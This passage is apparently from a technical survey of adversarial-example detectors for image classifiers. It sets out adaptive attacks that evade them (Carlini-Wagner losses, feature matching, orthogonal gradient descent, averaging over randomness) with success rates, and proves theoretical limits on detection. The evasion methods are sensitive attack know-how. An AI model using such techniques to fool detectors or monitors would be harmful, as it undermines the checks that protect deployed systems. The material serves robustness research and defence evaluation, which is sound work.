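If the top class has a logit of 6 and the detector's score is 0.5, the extra class gets a logit of 1.5 × 6 = 9. That is the highest logit, so the combined network flags the image. If the detector's score is −0.5, the extra class gets 0.5 × 6 = 3, and the image passes with the top class as its label. The rule works only if the top class's logit is positive, which it normally is.

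The attacker can now run the Carlini-Wagner attack on $G$ as if it were an ordinary classifier. The attack's loss is the amount by which the highest-scoring other class exceeds the target class, or zero if the target class scores highest. Suppose the target class scores 6 and the next ordinary class scores 4. If the detector flags the image and the extra class scores 9, the loss is 3, and the attack changes the image to evade the detector. Once the extra class's score falls to 3, the loss is zero and the attack goes back to shrinking the perturbation.

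Carlini and Wagner chose a mostly linear function so that a single constant $c$ would work throughout the search. Their original attack uses logits for the same reason.

### How much further the attacker has to go

In their 2017 retests, Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detectors they examined. For many of them, they measured how much the detector increased the average L2 distance between an image and its adversarial copy:

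| Detector | What it reads | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel classifier | Input | 2.05 to 2.31 | Less than 5% increase |
| Small network | Early hidden layer | – | 0.169 to 0.227 |
| Kernel density | Last hidden layer | 2.05 to 3.81 | Fails without an adaptive attack |
| Extra class | Output of a retrained classifier | 2.05 to 2.26 | Less than 5% increase |
| Disagreement under dropout | Output over many runs | 2.05 to 3.68 | About fivefold, to 1.1 |

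On CIFAR-10, the hidden-layer network raised the distance an attack needed by 34%, more than the pixel classifier did. But the resulting distance, 0.227, equals a change of about 1 to every number in the image on the 0–255 scale. The dropout score had a much larger effect, even though it uses only the classifier's output. It raised the distance to 1.1, a change of about 5 per number, which Carlini and Wagner still judged imperceptible.

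Two other detectors were easier to evade. An attacker can pass the test on late principal components by changing only the early ones. Blurring the image before classification didn't increase the distance between the original and adversarial images, because the blur amounts to one more convolutional layer, which the attacker can include in the network under attack.

Kernel density required a loss of its own. The attacker adds the penalty

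$$\max\big(-\log K(x') - m,\; 0\big),$$

where $m$ is the median of $-\log K$ over the training images. The penalty vanishes once the adversarial image has a higher density than half of the training images. Carlini and Wagner first found an image that fooled the classifier, then used it as the starting point for a search that also reduced the penalty. On MNIST, the resulting perturbations were large enough for people to begin to notice them.

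Their first attack on the dropout score included it in the combined function $G$, but the detector still caught 60% of the examples. The score depends on probabilities instead of logits, so its scale varied too much for the attack's single constant. They then removed the score from the objective and sampled many copies of the network, each with a fixed set of units switched off. They looked for one image that all the copies would assign to the target class. If all the copies do so, the outputs hardly vary and the score is low. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

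### Copying another image's activations

An attacker can also evade a detector by copying the activations of a clean image. Sabour and colleagues introduced this method in 2016, and researchers call the results feature adversaries. To make a photograph of a cat pass as a dog, the attacker picks a clean photograph of a dog, $x^*$, and searches within the budget for the image $x'$ that minimises

$$\|h_\ell(x') - h_\ell(x^*)\|_2^2.$$

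If the match at layer $\ell$ is exact, every later layer produces the same activations for both images, as long as no shortcut bypasses layer $\ell$. A detector that reads only layer $\ell$ or later layers then receives the same activations for the altered cat and the real dog, so it has to flag both or neither. The attacker doesn't need to know how the detector computes its score.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, describes attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier that uses activations from an intermediate layer of a VGG network and rejects images with unusual class probabilities. Minimising the detector's score directly did not work. Altering an image to match the class scores of a clean image from another class succeeded 99% of the time, and matching the clean image's activations at the VGG layer succeeded every time.

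Matching every layer at once is much harder. The attacker would have to minimise a weighted sum over all the layers,

$$\sum_\ell w_\ell\,\|h_\ell(x') - h_\ell(x^*)\|_2^2,$$

and the early layers are the main obstacle. The first layer of an image classifier often has more activations than the image has pixel values, so it can preserve nearly all the detail. Matching it exactly would then mean turning the cat photograph into the dog photograph. If two CIFAR-10 photographs differ by about 0.25 per number on the 0–1 scale, the L2 distance between them is about 14. A budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale allows a distance of at most 1.7. Late layers are easier to match because the network amplifies an aligned perturbation on the way to them.

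But the attacker doesn't usually need such a close match. If the detector scores each layer separately, the attacker doesn't need to alter the activations in the early layers. A detector that compares layers is harder to evade, because the early activations also have to be compatible with a dog.

Deep k-nearest neighbours is an intermediate case. It counts neighbours with the wrong label. A small change to the image usually doesn't change this count, so the count has no useful gradient. Feature matching avoids this problem by changing the image so that its activations move towards those of a clean image of a dog, whose neighbours are mostly dogs. Papernot and McDaniel used this kind of attack against their own method.

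In the earlier example, a cat photograph had ten cats and ten dogs among its neighbours, so its nonconformity for "dog" was 10. If the attacker makes the photograph match a typical dog from the second layer onwards, only the five cats in the first layer count against that label, and the nonconformity falls to 5. The attacker can therefore raise the image's credibility without matching a dog in the first layer. The increase depends on how many clean images also have a few neighbours with the wrong label.

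### Why designers' own attacks can fail

Local intrinsic dimensionality also depends on nearest neighbours. Ma and colleagues tried to evade their detector by modifying the Carlini-Wagner attack to penalise high dimensionality, but the attack never succeeded. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, explains why. The gradient shows how to change the distances to the current neighbours, but the neighbours change as the image moves, so following the gradient doesn't lead to a set of neighbours with a low dimension.

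The failure was also a sign that the attack's search had got stuck. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation, and a large enough change can always fool a classifier and a detector, for example replacing the cat photograph with one of a dog. An attack without a limit should therefore succeed every time.

Athalye and colleagues then evaded the detector without targeting it. They made high-confidence adversarial examples by changing each pixel value by at most 0.015 on the 0–1 scale, about half the usual limit for CIFAR-10. The classifier's accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector rated 97% of the adversarial images as clean, compared with 98% of unmodified test images. Ma and colleagues had told them that the method wasn't meant as a defence. Even so, the result shows that only some attacks produce adversarial examples with a high dimension.

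The noise test of Roth and colleagues failed for a different reason. Tramèr and colleagues split its score into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[Z(x+\eta)_z - Z(x+\eta)_y\big]}_{s_1} + \underbrace{Z(x)_y - Z(x)_z}_{s_2}.$$

The first part, $s_1$, is high if noise moves the image towards another class $z$, and the second, $s_2$, is high if the network is very confident in its label $y$. In the earlier example, the network gave the altered cat image logits of 12 for "dog" and 7 for "cat", which became 9 and 8 under noise. So $s_1$ is 8 − 9 = −1, $s_2$ is 12 − 7 = 5, and the total is 4.

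PGD keeps raising the network's confidence, so it produces a large $s_2$. The Carlini-Wagner attack stops near the class boundary, where $s_2$ is small but noise easily changes the label, so $s_1$ is large. Roth and colleagues had tested their detector against a PGD attack that took the noise into account, but that attack lowered only $s_1$. To evade the detector, an attacker needs an image for which the network's confidence and the label's resistance to noise are both ordinary.

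Tramèr and colleagues produced such images by copying the logits of a clean image from another class, which is feature matching at the last step before the softmax. They used CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, for which Roth and colleagues had reported a detection rate of 71.4%. The attack always fooled the classifier. The detector caught 17% of the images when it used one kind of noise and 10% when it used ten. More kinds of noise made detection worse because the defender had to loosen the thresholds to keep the false positive rate the same. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged the matching objective over random noise, the detection rate fell to zero.

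This attack may not work on every classifier. Tramèr and colleagues note that matching another image's logits is hard on a network trained on adversarial examples.

### Gradients that conflict

A combined objective can fail even when both gradients are accurate. An attack might push the detector's score far below the threshold while the classifier still gives the correct label. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, call this perturbation waste, because the attack uses up its perturbation budget on a goal it has already reached. No fixed weight between the two goals is sure to prevent this, since the best weight can change during the search.

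A simpler remedy is selective descent. At each step, the attack follows only the classifier's gradient if the classifier doesn't yet give the input the target label, and only the detector's gradient if it does.

Selective descent can still undo its own work if the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions. The orthogonal version removes the part of each step that would affect the other goal. Let $u$ be the direction that moves the image towards the target class and $v$ the direction that lowers the detector's score. When the attack is working on the classifier, it uses

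$$u_\perp = u - \frac{u\cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\,v.$$

Take an image with only two pixels, where $u = (3, 4)$ and $v = (-10, 0)$. Adding the two directions gives $(-7, 4)$. Its dot product with $u$ is −21 + 16 = −5, so this step moves the image away from the target class. The dot product of $u$ and $v$ is −30 and $\|v\|^2$ is 100, so the orthogonal step is

$$(3,4) + 0.3\,(-10, 0) = (0, 4).$$

This step still moves towards the target class and, if it is small, leaves the detector's score almost unchanged. In an image with thousands of pixels, some useful direction usually remains after the projection, although nothing would remain if $u$ and $v$ pointed in exactly opposite directions.

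Bryniarski and colleagues tested the orthogonal attack on four detectors that nobody had yet broken, and the selective attack on three of them. Two of the four allow a comparison of hidden-layer and input-level detection.

The hidden-layer detector was Dense-Layer-Analysis, which Sperl, Kao and colleagues introduced in *DLA* (2019). It joins the activations of all the classifier's fully connected layers into one vector and passes it to a six-layer "alarm" network trained on clean and adversarial examples. In their CIFAR-10 tests with attackers who ignored the detector, it wrongly flagged an average of 22% of clean inputs and missed an average of 16% of attacks.

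Sperl and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack, using Carlini and Wagner's loss and code. On MNIST, the detector raised the average L2 distance between the original and adversarial images by 62%, and 99% of the attacks succeeded. On CIFAR-10, the distance rose from 0.14 to 5.06, and 84.1% succeeded. A distance of 5.06 is equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 23 on the 0–255 scale, so the detector seemed to make attacks far more difficult.

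The input-level detector uses a method from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images. It takes the differences between neighbouring pixels and estimates how often each difference follows another. Even a perturbation that no one can see disturbs these frequencies. The original method rounds and counts the differences, which gives an attacker no gradient, so Bryniarski and colleagues built a smooth approximation and used its gradients. They also replaced the original classifier with a small neural network, so they tested the pixel statistics and not the exact published detector.

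Of the other two, the Honeypot defence builds weak spots into the classifier on purpose, then flags images whose activations resemble those the weak spots produce. The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the classifier's output with that of a second classifier that transforms the image first.

The table shows the share of attacks that both reached a randomly chosen target class and passed the detector, at a false positive rate of 5%. The budgets are on the 0–1 scale:

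| Detector | What it reads | Original tests | Orthogonal, 0.01 | Selective, 0.01 | Orthogonal, 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense-Layer-Analysis | Hidden layers | At most 13% | 37% | 83% | 100% |
| Honeypot | Activations | 2% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | Output of two classifiers | At most 9% | 93% | 91% | 100% |
| Steganalysis | Input | 3% | 98.8% | – | 100% |

With the smaller budget, Dense-Layer-Analysis resisted attack better than steganalysis, but the steganalysis test used ImageNet and the other three used CIFAR-10. A typical ImageNet input has about 49 times as many pixel values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the same budget lets the attacker combine many more small changes. The orthogonal attack was also much less effective against Dense-Layer-Analysis than the selective attack, so part of the detector's apparent resistance came from the choice of attack.

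With the larger budget, both detectors failed completely. Even when Bryniarski and colleagues set the threshold so that Dense-Layer-Analysis flagged half of all clean images, 86.5% of selective attacks evaded it. A budget of 0.031 limits the L2 distance on CIFAR-10 to about 1.7, a third of the average distance that Sperl and colleagues' attack had needed. That attack had no fixed limit, so its 84.1% success rate probably means that the search got stuck. Sperl and colleagues later confirmed that the new adversarial examples evaded their detector.

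### Randomness and secrecy

One defense against adaptive attacks is to make the detector unpredictable, so that an image that passes on one run may fail on the next. After their 2017 retests, Carlini and Wagner considered randomness the most promising direction. If the network switches off units at random, an attacker needs an image that works for nearly every choice of units. Carlini and Wagner found making such an image about as hard as making an adversarial example that transfers to another network.

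The standard answer to randomness is to average over it. For a network $f_r$ with random choices $r$,

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[f_r(x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\nabla_x f_r(x)\big],$$

so the attacker can run the network several times, compute a gradient each time and follow the average. Ten runs per step were enough for Athalye and colleagues to defeat a classifier that randomly drops units in every layer. At a budget of 0.031, its accuracy fell to zero. Averaging also needs a suitable objective, as the failed attack by Roth and colleagues shows.

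Randomness also lets an attacker succeed by resubmitting the same image. If a detector makes fresh random choices on each run and catches an image 90% of the time, the chance that the image passes at least once in 20 attempts is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%. An operator could limit attempts or block a user after several alarms, but this requires tracking users' behaviour as well as running the detector.

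Defenders can keep parts of the detector secret, such as which layers it reads. Metzen and colleagues point out that a service can keep the detector's output internal even though it often has to show users the classifier's label. But a user whose request fails may be able to infer that the detector flagged it.

Keeping the parameters secret gave little protection in Carlini and Wagner's tests. They trained two copies of the hidden-layer network on separate halves of the data, attacked one copy and tried the resulting images on the other. On MNIST, 84% of the attacks transferred, and 98% did when the perturbations were 28% larger. They evaded kernel density using only 5% of the training images, none of which the defender had used, and needed no larger perturbations than before. Against the dropout score, 90% of the attacks transferred, and 98% did when the perturbations were 15% larger.

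These tests don't cover a secret choice of layers, but an attacker could treat that choice as another kind of randomness. A detector that picks three of 12 layers has 220 possible combinations. The attacker could train detectors for a sample of them and search for an image that evades them all. Feature matching might take less computation, since a close match at the earliest of the 12 layers affects all the later ones. The tests of Layer Regression also showed that some sets of layers work much worse than others, so choosing at random can weaken the defense.

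### Training on adaptive attacks

Metzen and colleagues hardened their detector by training it on the attack that had defeated it. Their method, dynamic training, creates new adversarial examples for every small batch of images. The attack alters each image with a probability of 50%, picks σ at random between 0 and 1, and always targets the current version of the detector. Training was stable, although they had worried that the attack and the detector might keep undoing each other's progress. The new detector was more than 70% accurate for every value of σ, compared with 50% for guessing.

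They suggest that the images that fool both networks become rarer and more irregular, which makes them hard to find by following gradients. If they are right about the irregularity, some of the improvement might disappear against a better search. The test also used the same type of attack as the training, with a budget of 1 on the 0–255 scale.

*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) applies the same idea. It describes the training as a game in which the attacker changes the image to raise the detector's loss and the defender changes the detector's parameters to lower it. Neither side can find its best move exactly, so the method uses attacks such as PGD to approximate the attacker's best move.

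Tramèr and colleagues retested a defence that trains one detector per class on adversarial examples, and showed how much the result depends on the attack. When the classifier chooses a class, that class's detector checks whether the image belongs to it. The designers' attack raised the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors, although only the chosen class's detector mattered. Tramèr and colleagues picked one target class at a time and raised only that detector's score. At a false positive rate of 5%, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 30% to 11%.

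A second version uses the detectors as the classifier, and its robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, which is lower than ordinary adversarial training achieves. Neither version's accuracy fell to zero, though, and longer attacks with more starting points lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. Tramèr and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone could reduce it much further, so training on adaptive attacks seems to provide some protection.

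*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, November 2026) presents a signature-guided method that also trains on adaptive attacks but uses the hidden layers to guide them. The method leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier. For each class, it selects up to 256 late-layer activations that best distinguish clean images of that class from attacked images that the classifier assigns to it. The class's signature is the set of typical values these activations take on clean images of that class.

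To create a training example from an image with the correct label $y$, the method picks a wrong class $r$ and searches for the image $x'$ that minimises

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x'), r\big) - \mathrm{CE}\big(g(x'), y\big) + 0.05\,S(x', r).$$

Here CE is the cross-entropy loss, $f$ is the classifier and $g$ is the verifier. The first term pushes the classifier towards the wrong class, and the second pushes the verifier away from the correct one. The penalty $S$ is high if the activations don't resemble the signature of the wrong class. The verifier then learns to give these images their original labels.

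After training, the method no longer reads activations. The classifier picks a class $\hat y$, and the suspicion score is one minus the probability that the verifier assigns to that class. If the classifier labels an image "dog" and the verifier gives "dog" a probability of 20%, the score is 0.8. Each class has its own threshold, chosen on clean images to target a false positive rate of 5%.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked the verifier and four simpler detectors, each time optimising against the detector's own score. The budget was 8 on the 0–255 scale. The table shows the share of successful attacks on the classifier that the detector accepted:

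| Detector | What it reads | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Input and the classifier's label | 57% | 57% | 51% |
| Simplified Mahalanobis distance | Hidden layers | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Logistic regression on activations | Hidden layers | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Highest class probability | Output | 99% | 97% | 100% |
| Energy, a score based on all the logits | Output | 99% | 97% | 100% |

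The hidden-layer and output-level baselines were almost equally ineffective. On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis score had an AUC of 0.0055, so it ranked nearly every attacked image as safer than nearly every clean one. The verifier's AUC was about 0.8 on all three datasets. Two attack procedures not used in its training did no better against it than PGD, although both had the same kind of budget. Still, more than half of the attacks got through, and at a false positive rate of 1% the verifier detected only 22–29% of them.

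The improvement came from training on adaptive attacks, not from the hidden-layer signatures. Removing adaptive training lowered the AUC from 0.817 to 0.010 in a CIFAR-10 test. The average AUC rose from 0.791 to 0.832 when the signatures were removed, although they did make the verifier more accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images.

The verifier was also much weaker against a different kind of perturbation. An attack in the style of Carlini and Wagner's, with an L2 limit of 3.0, evaded it 96% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 95% on SVHN, but only 38% on STL-10. Image size may explain the difference. For a CIFAR-10 or SVHN image, the training budget allows an L2 distance of at most 1.7, so the attack could use perturbations well beyond the size of any the verifier was trained on. A full-size STL-10 image has 27,648 numbers, so the same budget allows a distance of up to 5.2, which is above the attack's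 limit.

### Layer Regression, NeuroTrace and GraphRectify

Adaptive tests matter most for recent detectors with very high scores against oblivious attackers. One of these is NeuroTrace, which its designers didn't test against adaptive attackers. Like Dense-Layer-Analysis, it passes activations to a second neural network that learns from clean and adversarial examples. Its graphs leave out weak units, and this abrupt cutoff could interfere with an attacker's gradients. But an attacker could replace the cutoff with a smooth approximation, as Bryniarski and colleagues did for steganalysis.

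GraphRectify tests its detector against adaptive attacks, but blocking gradients through the old classifier may have weakened them. Repeating the test without blocking those gradients would show how much of the detector's AUC remains.

Mumcu and Yilmaz added an adaptive test to the 2025 version of Layer Regression, using a PGD attack that also tries to keep the regression error low. The inequality derived earlier shows what such an attack has to achieve. To stay below a threshold $h$, the attacker needs

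$$\Delta_f \ge \Delta_u - e - h,$$

where $\Delta_u$ is the change in the late activations, $\Delta_f$ is the change in the regressor's prediction and $e$ is the error on the clean image. If changing the label moves the late activations by 10, the clean error is 2 and the threshold is 4, the prediction has to move by at least 4. The attacker therefore can't leave the early layers as they were.

Having to fool the regressor as well as the classifier makes an attack harder, but the regressor is a small neural network trained only on clean images, and a small change to its input may be enough to move its prediction. An attack that fails may have put too much of its budget into one of these two goals. Selective and orthogonal gradient descent would be better tests.

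Athalye and colleagues list several signs that an attack has failed for technical reasons: a single-step attack does better than one with many steps, random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed, a larger perturbation budget doesn't increase the success rate, or an unlimited budget doesn't raise it to 100%. Running these checks on Layer Regression and GraphRectify would help show whether the detectors resist adaptive attacks or the attacks were too weak.

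## Limits that apply wherever the detector looks

The attacks in the previous section each defeated a particular detector, but two general results apply to all detectors, including new ones designed to avoid the earlier mistakes. The data-processing inequality limits how much information about an attack the hidden layers can contain. A theorem by Florian Tramèr shows that detecting every attack within a perturbation budget is nearly as hard as classifying the attacked images correctly.

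### Activations add no information

A classifier computes its activations $h(x)$ from the input $x$. If a hidden-layer detector applies a rule $r$ to those activations, then $r(h(x))$ is also a function of $x$, so a detector that starts from the pixels and computes this function flags exactly the same images. The best possible input detector is therefore at least as good as the best possible hidden-layer detector.

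The data-processing inequality expresses this in bits. Let $A$ be 1 if someone attacked the input $X$ and 0 if not. The mutual information $I(A;X)$ is the amount by which knowing $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $A$. If half of all inputs are attacks, it ranges from 0 bits, when the input reveals nothing, to 1 bit, when it settles the question. For a fixed classifier,

$$I(A;h(X)) \le I(A;X).$$

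The proof adds up the information in $X$ and $h(X)$ together in two ways:

$$I(A;X) + I(A;h(X)\mid X) = I(A;h(X)) + I(A;X\mid h(X)).$$

The second term on the left is zero because anyone who has the input can compute the activations and so learns nothing new from them. The last term on the right can't be negative, so the inequality follows.

Wang and Cullina (2026) point out in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer* that the hidden layers of convolutional networks often contain more numbers than the input. A layer with 64 feature maps of 32 × 32 computes 65,536 numbers from the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image, but this adds no information about the image. A layer can also lose information. For example, a ReLU unit that computes $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ outputs zero for both (0.2, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.9), so a detector that reads only this unit can't tell the two inputs apart.

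### What the hidden layers do provide

The inequality holds for a fixed classifier and ignores the cost of finding a good detector. An input-level detector, however, doesn't use the classifier's weights $W$. If the detector has to work with a classifier whose weights it doesn't know, the limit becomes

$$I(A;h_W(X)) \le I(A;X,W),$$

and the activations can then reveal more than the input alone.

Suppose every clean image is plain grey with harmless noise that randomly raises or lowers each of ten pixels by 0.01. An attacker moves each pixel by the same amount, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative. If the detector has no access to the weights' signs and all combinations of signs are equally likely, it can't distinguish the attacked image from a noisy one. Given the signs, it can count how many pixel changes match them. All ten match in an attacked image, but in only 1 of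 1,024 noisy ones. A hidden unit with those weights makes a similar comparison by computing the weighted sum of the pixels.

A detector that has both the input and the weights can run the classifier itself and compute every activation, so the advantage of reading hidden layers is practical. A detector that reads features the classifier has already learned may need fewer examples and less computation, as the earlier comparison between Layer Regression and EPS-AD suggests.

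### A robust detector gives a robust classifier

Tramèr's theorem, in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, treats the classifier and its detector as one system $D$, which either labels an input or rejects it. For a clean image $x$ with the correct label $y$, the system is robust at distance ε if it meets two conditions:

- It gives $x$ the label $y$.
- It either gives the label $y$ to, or rejects, every input $\hat x$ with $d(x,\hat x) \le \varepsilon$.

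The robust error of $D$ is the share of images on which it fails either condition. Rejecting a clean image counts as an error, so a system can't score well by rejecting everything. An ordinary classifier can't reject, so to be robust it must label every such $\hat x$ correctly.

According to the theorem, anyone who has a system $D$ with robust error β at distance ε can build a classifier $C$ with robust error of at most β at distance ε/2. The clean error of $C$ is also no higher than that of $D$. Given an input $\hat x$, the classifier works as follows:

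1. Run $D$ on $\hat x$. If $D$ gives a label, output it.
2. If $D$ rejects $\hat x$, search for any input $x'$ within ε/2 of $\hat x$ that $D$ accepts, and output the label of $x'$.
3. If there is no such input, output a random label.

To prove the theorem, take a clean image $x$ on which $D$ is robust at distance ε, and let an attacker move it to some $\hat x$ within ε/2. If $D$ accepts $\hat x$, the label must be $y$. If $D$ rejects it, the search can't come up empty, because $x$ itself is within ε/2 of $\hat x$ and $D$ accepts it. The search may find a different input $x'$, but the triangle inequality gives

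$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat x) + d(\hat x,x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon.$$

Since $D$ accepts $x'$ and is robust out to ε, the label of $x'$ must also be $y$. So $C$ is right wherever $D$ is robust.

Suppose each image is a single number, with clean cats at 0 and clean dogs at 10. The system answers "cat" up to 2 and "dog" from 8, and rejects everything in between. It is robust at distance 6 because an attacker who starts from 0 can get no further than 6, where the system rejects the input. The new classifier should then withstand attacks of size 3. If an attacker moves a cat from 0 to 3, the system rejects it, and the classifier searches from 0 to 6. The only accepted inputs in that range are from 0 to 2, all labelled "cat", so the classifier answers "cat". An attack of size 5 could defeat it, because the search from 2 to 8 finds both a cat and a dog.

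Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits either 000 or 111, the receiver can detect one or two changed digits but can correct only one, by choosing the closer codeword.

The proof uses only the system's answers, so it doesn't matter how the system computes them. Checking the activations of every layer makes $D$ a more complicated function of the input, but the theorem still applies.

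Some known limits on classifiers therefore carry over to detectors. Tsipras and colleagues proved that on certain tasks, any classifier with low clean error has a minimum robust error at some distance ε. A system with a detector and equally low clean error must have at least this minimum robust error at distance 2ε. Tramèr's paper gives this distance as ε/2, but the theorem supports only 2ε.

### From a classifier back to a detector

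Conversely, a classifier with robust error β at distance ε/2 can be turned into a detector with robust error of at most β at distance ε. The detector rejects an input if the classifier gives any point within ε/2 of it a different label. In the example, a classifier that switches from "cat" to "dog" at 5 is robust at distance 3. The resulting detector rejects inputs between 2 and 8, as the original system did.

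Suppose the classifier correctly labels every point within ε/2 of a clean image $x$, and an attacker moves $x$ by up to ε to a point $\hat x$ that the classifier mislabels. The midpoint of $x$ and $\hat x$ is within ε/2 of both. The classifier therefore labels the midpoint correctly, so the detector finds two different labels within ε/2 of $\hat x$ and rejects $\hat x$.

Tramèr states the converse for any distance measure, but this proof requires a point halfway between two images. Such a point always exists under the L2 and L-infinity distances, but not when distance is the number of changed pixels. If two images differ in three pixels, every image differs from at least one of them in two or more pixels, which is more than half of three.

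The converse can also reduce clean accuracy. The top classifier on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 93.68% on CIFAR-10 and a robust accuracy of 73.71% at a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. A detector built from it would cover a budget of 16, but it would reject about 20% of clean images even though the classifier labels them correctly.

### What published detectors implied

Tramèr used the theorem to check the results of 14 published detectors. Where a paper reported only error rates, he used the bound

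$$\text{robust accuracy} \ge 1 - \text{false positive rate} - \text{false negative rate} - \text{clean error}.$$

For example, a detector by Raghuram and colleagues had a false positive rate of 20%, a false negative rate of 19% and a clean error of 5% on CIFAR-10, which gives a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The detector was tested with an L2 budget of 4, so the theorem implies that a classifier can reach the same robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had a robust accuracy of 10% at that distance.

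Twelve of the 14 implied a classifier more robust than the best one available. The table shows some of the detectors from earlier sections, with L-infinity budgets on the 0–255 scale:

| Detector | What it reads | Dataset and budget | Implied accuracy at half the budget | Best classifier at that distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | Input | ImageNet, L-infinity 10 | At least 76% | 30% |
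| LID | Hidden layers | MNIST, L2 4.2 | At least 99% | 72% |
| NIC | Hidden layers | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 4 | At least 96% | 85% |
| Mahalanobis (Lee and colleagues) | Hidden layers | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 20 | At least 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | Output | ImageNet, L2 1.0 | At least 67% | 54% |
| Noise test (Roth and colleagues) | Output | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8 | At least 66% | 79% |

The Mahalanobis detector's results imply a classifier that labels at least 81% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under any perturbation of up to 10, compared with 59% for the best classifier. Tramèr describes 12 of the 14 detectors as implying robustness far beyond the state of the art. The two exceptions were the noise test and a detector by Jha and colleagues. The margins vary among the 12, and one ImageNet detector implied an accuracy of only 7%, compared with 5% for the best classifier.

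Tramèr argues that the implied classifier would be a breakthrough even though it is too slow to use, because nobody knows how to turn extra computing time into robustness. The obstacle seems to be a lack of data. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images but far less on new ones. The theorem's construction needs no training data beyond what the detector used, so a simple statistical test on activations would have to overcome that lack of data to be a robust detector. The test is much more likely to fail against some attacks.

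Most of the 14 papers tested only fixed attacks, which explains most of the excess. Lee and colleagues measured how well they could detect particular attacks, and those measurements can be accurate even if their detector isn't robust. Tramèr's check shows only that the same rates are unlikely to hold against every attack within the budget.

### Have classifiers caught up?

Classifiers have improved since Tramèr's survey. The best robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 is 73.71%. For ImageNet, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a best result of 62.12% at a budget of 4. The newest classifier on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better ones may exist.

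Robust accuracy can only fall as the budget grows, which settles several cases:

- The Mahalanobis detector implies 81% at a distance of 10. The best CIFAR-10 classifier has 73.71% at 8, so the claim is still too high.
- NIC implies 96% on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 2. No robust classifier on the leaderboard labels more than 95.23% of clean images correctly, so this claim is also too high.
- Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector implies 76% at a distance of 5, compared with 62.12% at 4 for the best ImageNet classifier. The comparison is approximate because they used the smaller Tiny-ImageNet.
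- NIC also implies 68% on ImageNet at a distance of 1. The leaderboard can't settle this one, because its top classifier has 62.12% at 4 and 78.80% on clean images, and its accuracy at 1 lies somewhere in between.

The 66% accuracy implied by the noise test is still unsurprising, since classifiers now exceed it at twice the required distance. But Tramèr and colleagues reduced the test's detection rate to zero, so a detector can pass this plausibility check and still fail completely.

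The implied classifiers would also avoid most of the loss in clean accuracy seen in robust classifiers so far. Bunzel compared 184 robust classifiers with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design. The robust classifiers' clean accuracy was 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points lower on average, depending on the dataset and budget. Tramèr's construction preserves clean accuracy, so applying it to an ordinary classifier and a robust detector with few false alarms would remove most of that gap.

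### A stable regressor would be a robust classifier

For Layer Regression, which predicts late activations from earlier ones, there is a more direct argument that needs no slow search. The regressor $f$ predicts the activations $u(x)$ of the last hidden layer, and the classifier computes its logits from those activations:

$$Z(x)_k = w_k \cdot u(x) + b_k.$$

A defender could replace $u(x)$ with the prediction $f(v(x))$ and label the image using the resulting logits. This substitute classifier takes hardly more computation than the detector.

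Let $e$ be the regressor's error on a clean image, and let $\Delta_f$ be the most that an attack within the budget can move its prediction. By the triangle inequality, the prediction for the attacked image is within $e + \Delta_f$ of the clean activations $u(x)$. The distance from $u(x)$ to the nearest activations that would get a different label is

$$\rho = \min_{k \ne y} \frac{Z(x)_y - Z(x)_k}{\|w_y - w_k\|}.$$

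The substitute classifier therefore gives the correct label under every attack within the budget if $\rho > e + \Delta_f$.

An attack that changes the original classifier's label has to move the late activations by at least ρ. By the condition derived earlier, the detector catches every such attack if $\rho > h + e + \Delta_f$, where $h$ is its threshold. This condition is stricter than the one for the substitute classifier, so whenever it guarantees detection, the defender already has a robust classifier at the full budget. In the earlier example, with a clean error of 2 and a prediction that can move by 0.5, guaranteed detection needs ρ to exceed 6.5, while the substitute classifier needs it to exceed only 2.5.

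Mumcu and Yilmaz similarly assume in their 2024 theory that $f$, which predicts the class probabilities, is stable. This means that a small change to the input changes each probability by at most a small δ. If $f$ gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, "cat" stays ahead for any δ below 0.4. An accurate $f$ with this property would be a robust classifier.

A small network trained only on clean images is unlikely to be that stable. On RobustBench, an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 classifier has a robust accuracy of 0%, and the 73.71% result took a very large network and 300 million synthetic images. The regressor can still detect attacks that aren't optimized against it, because they don't search for the changes that would change its prediction.

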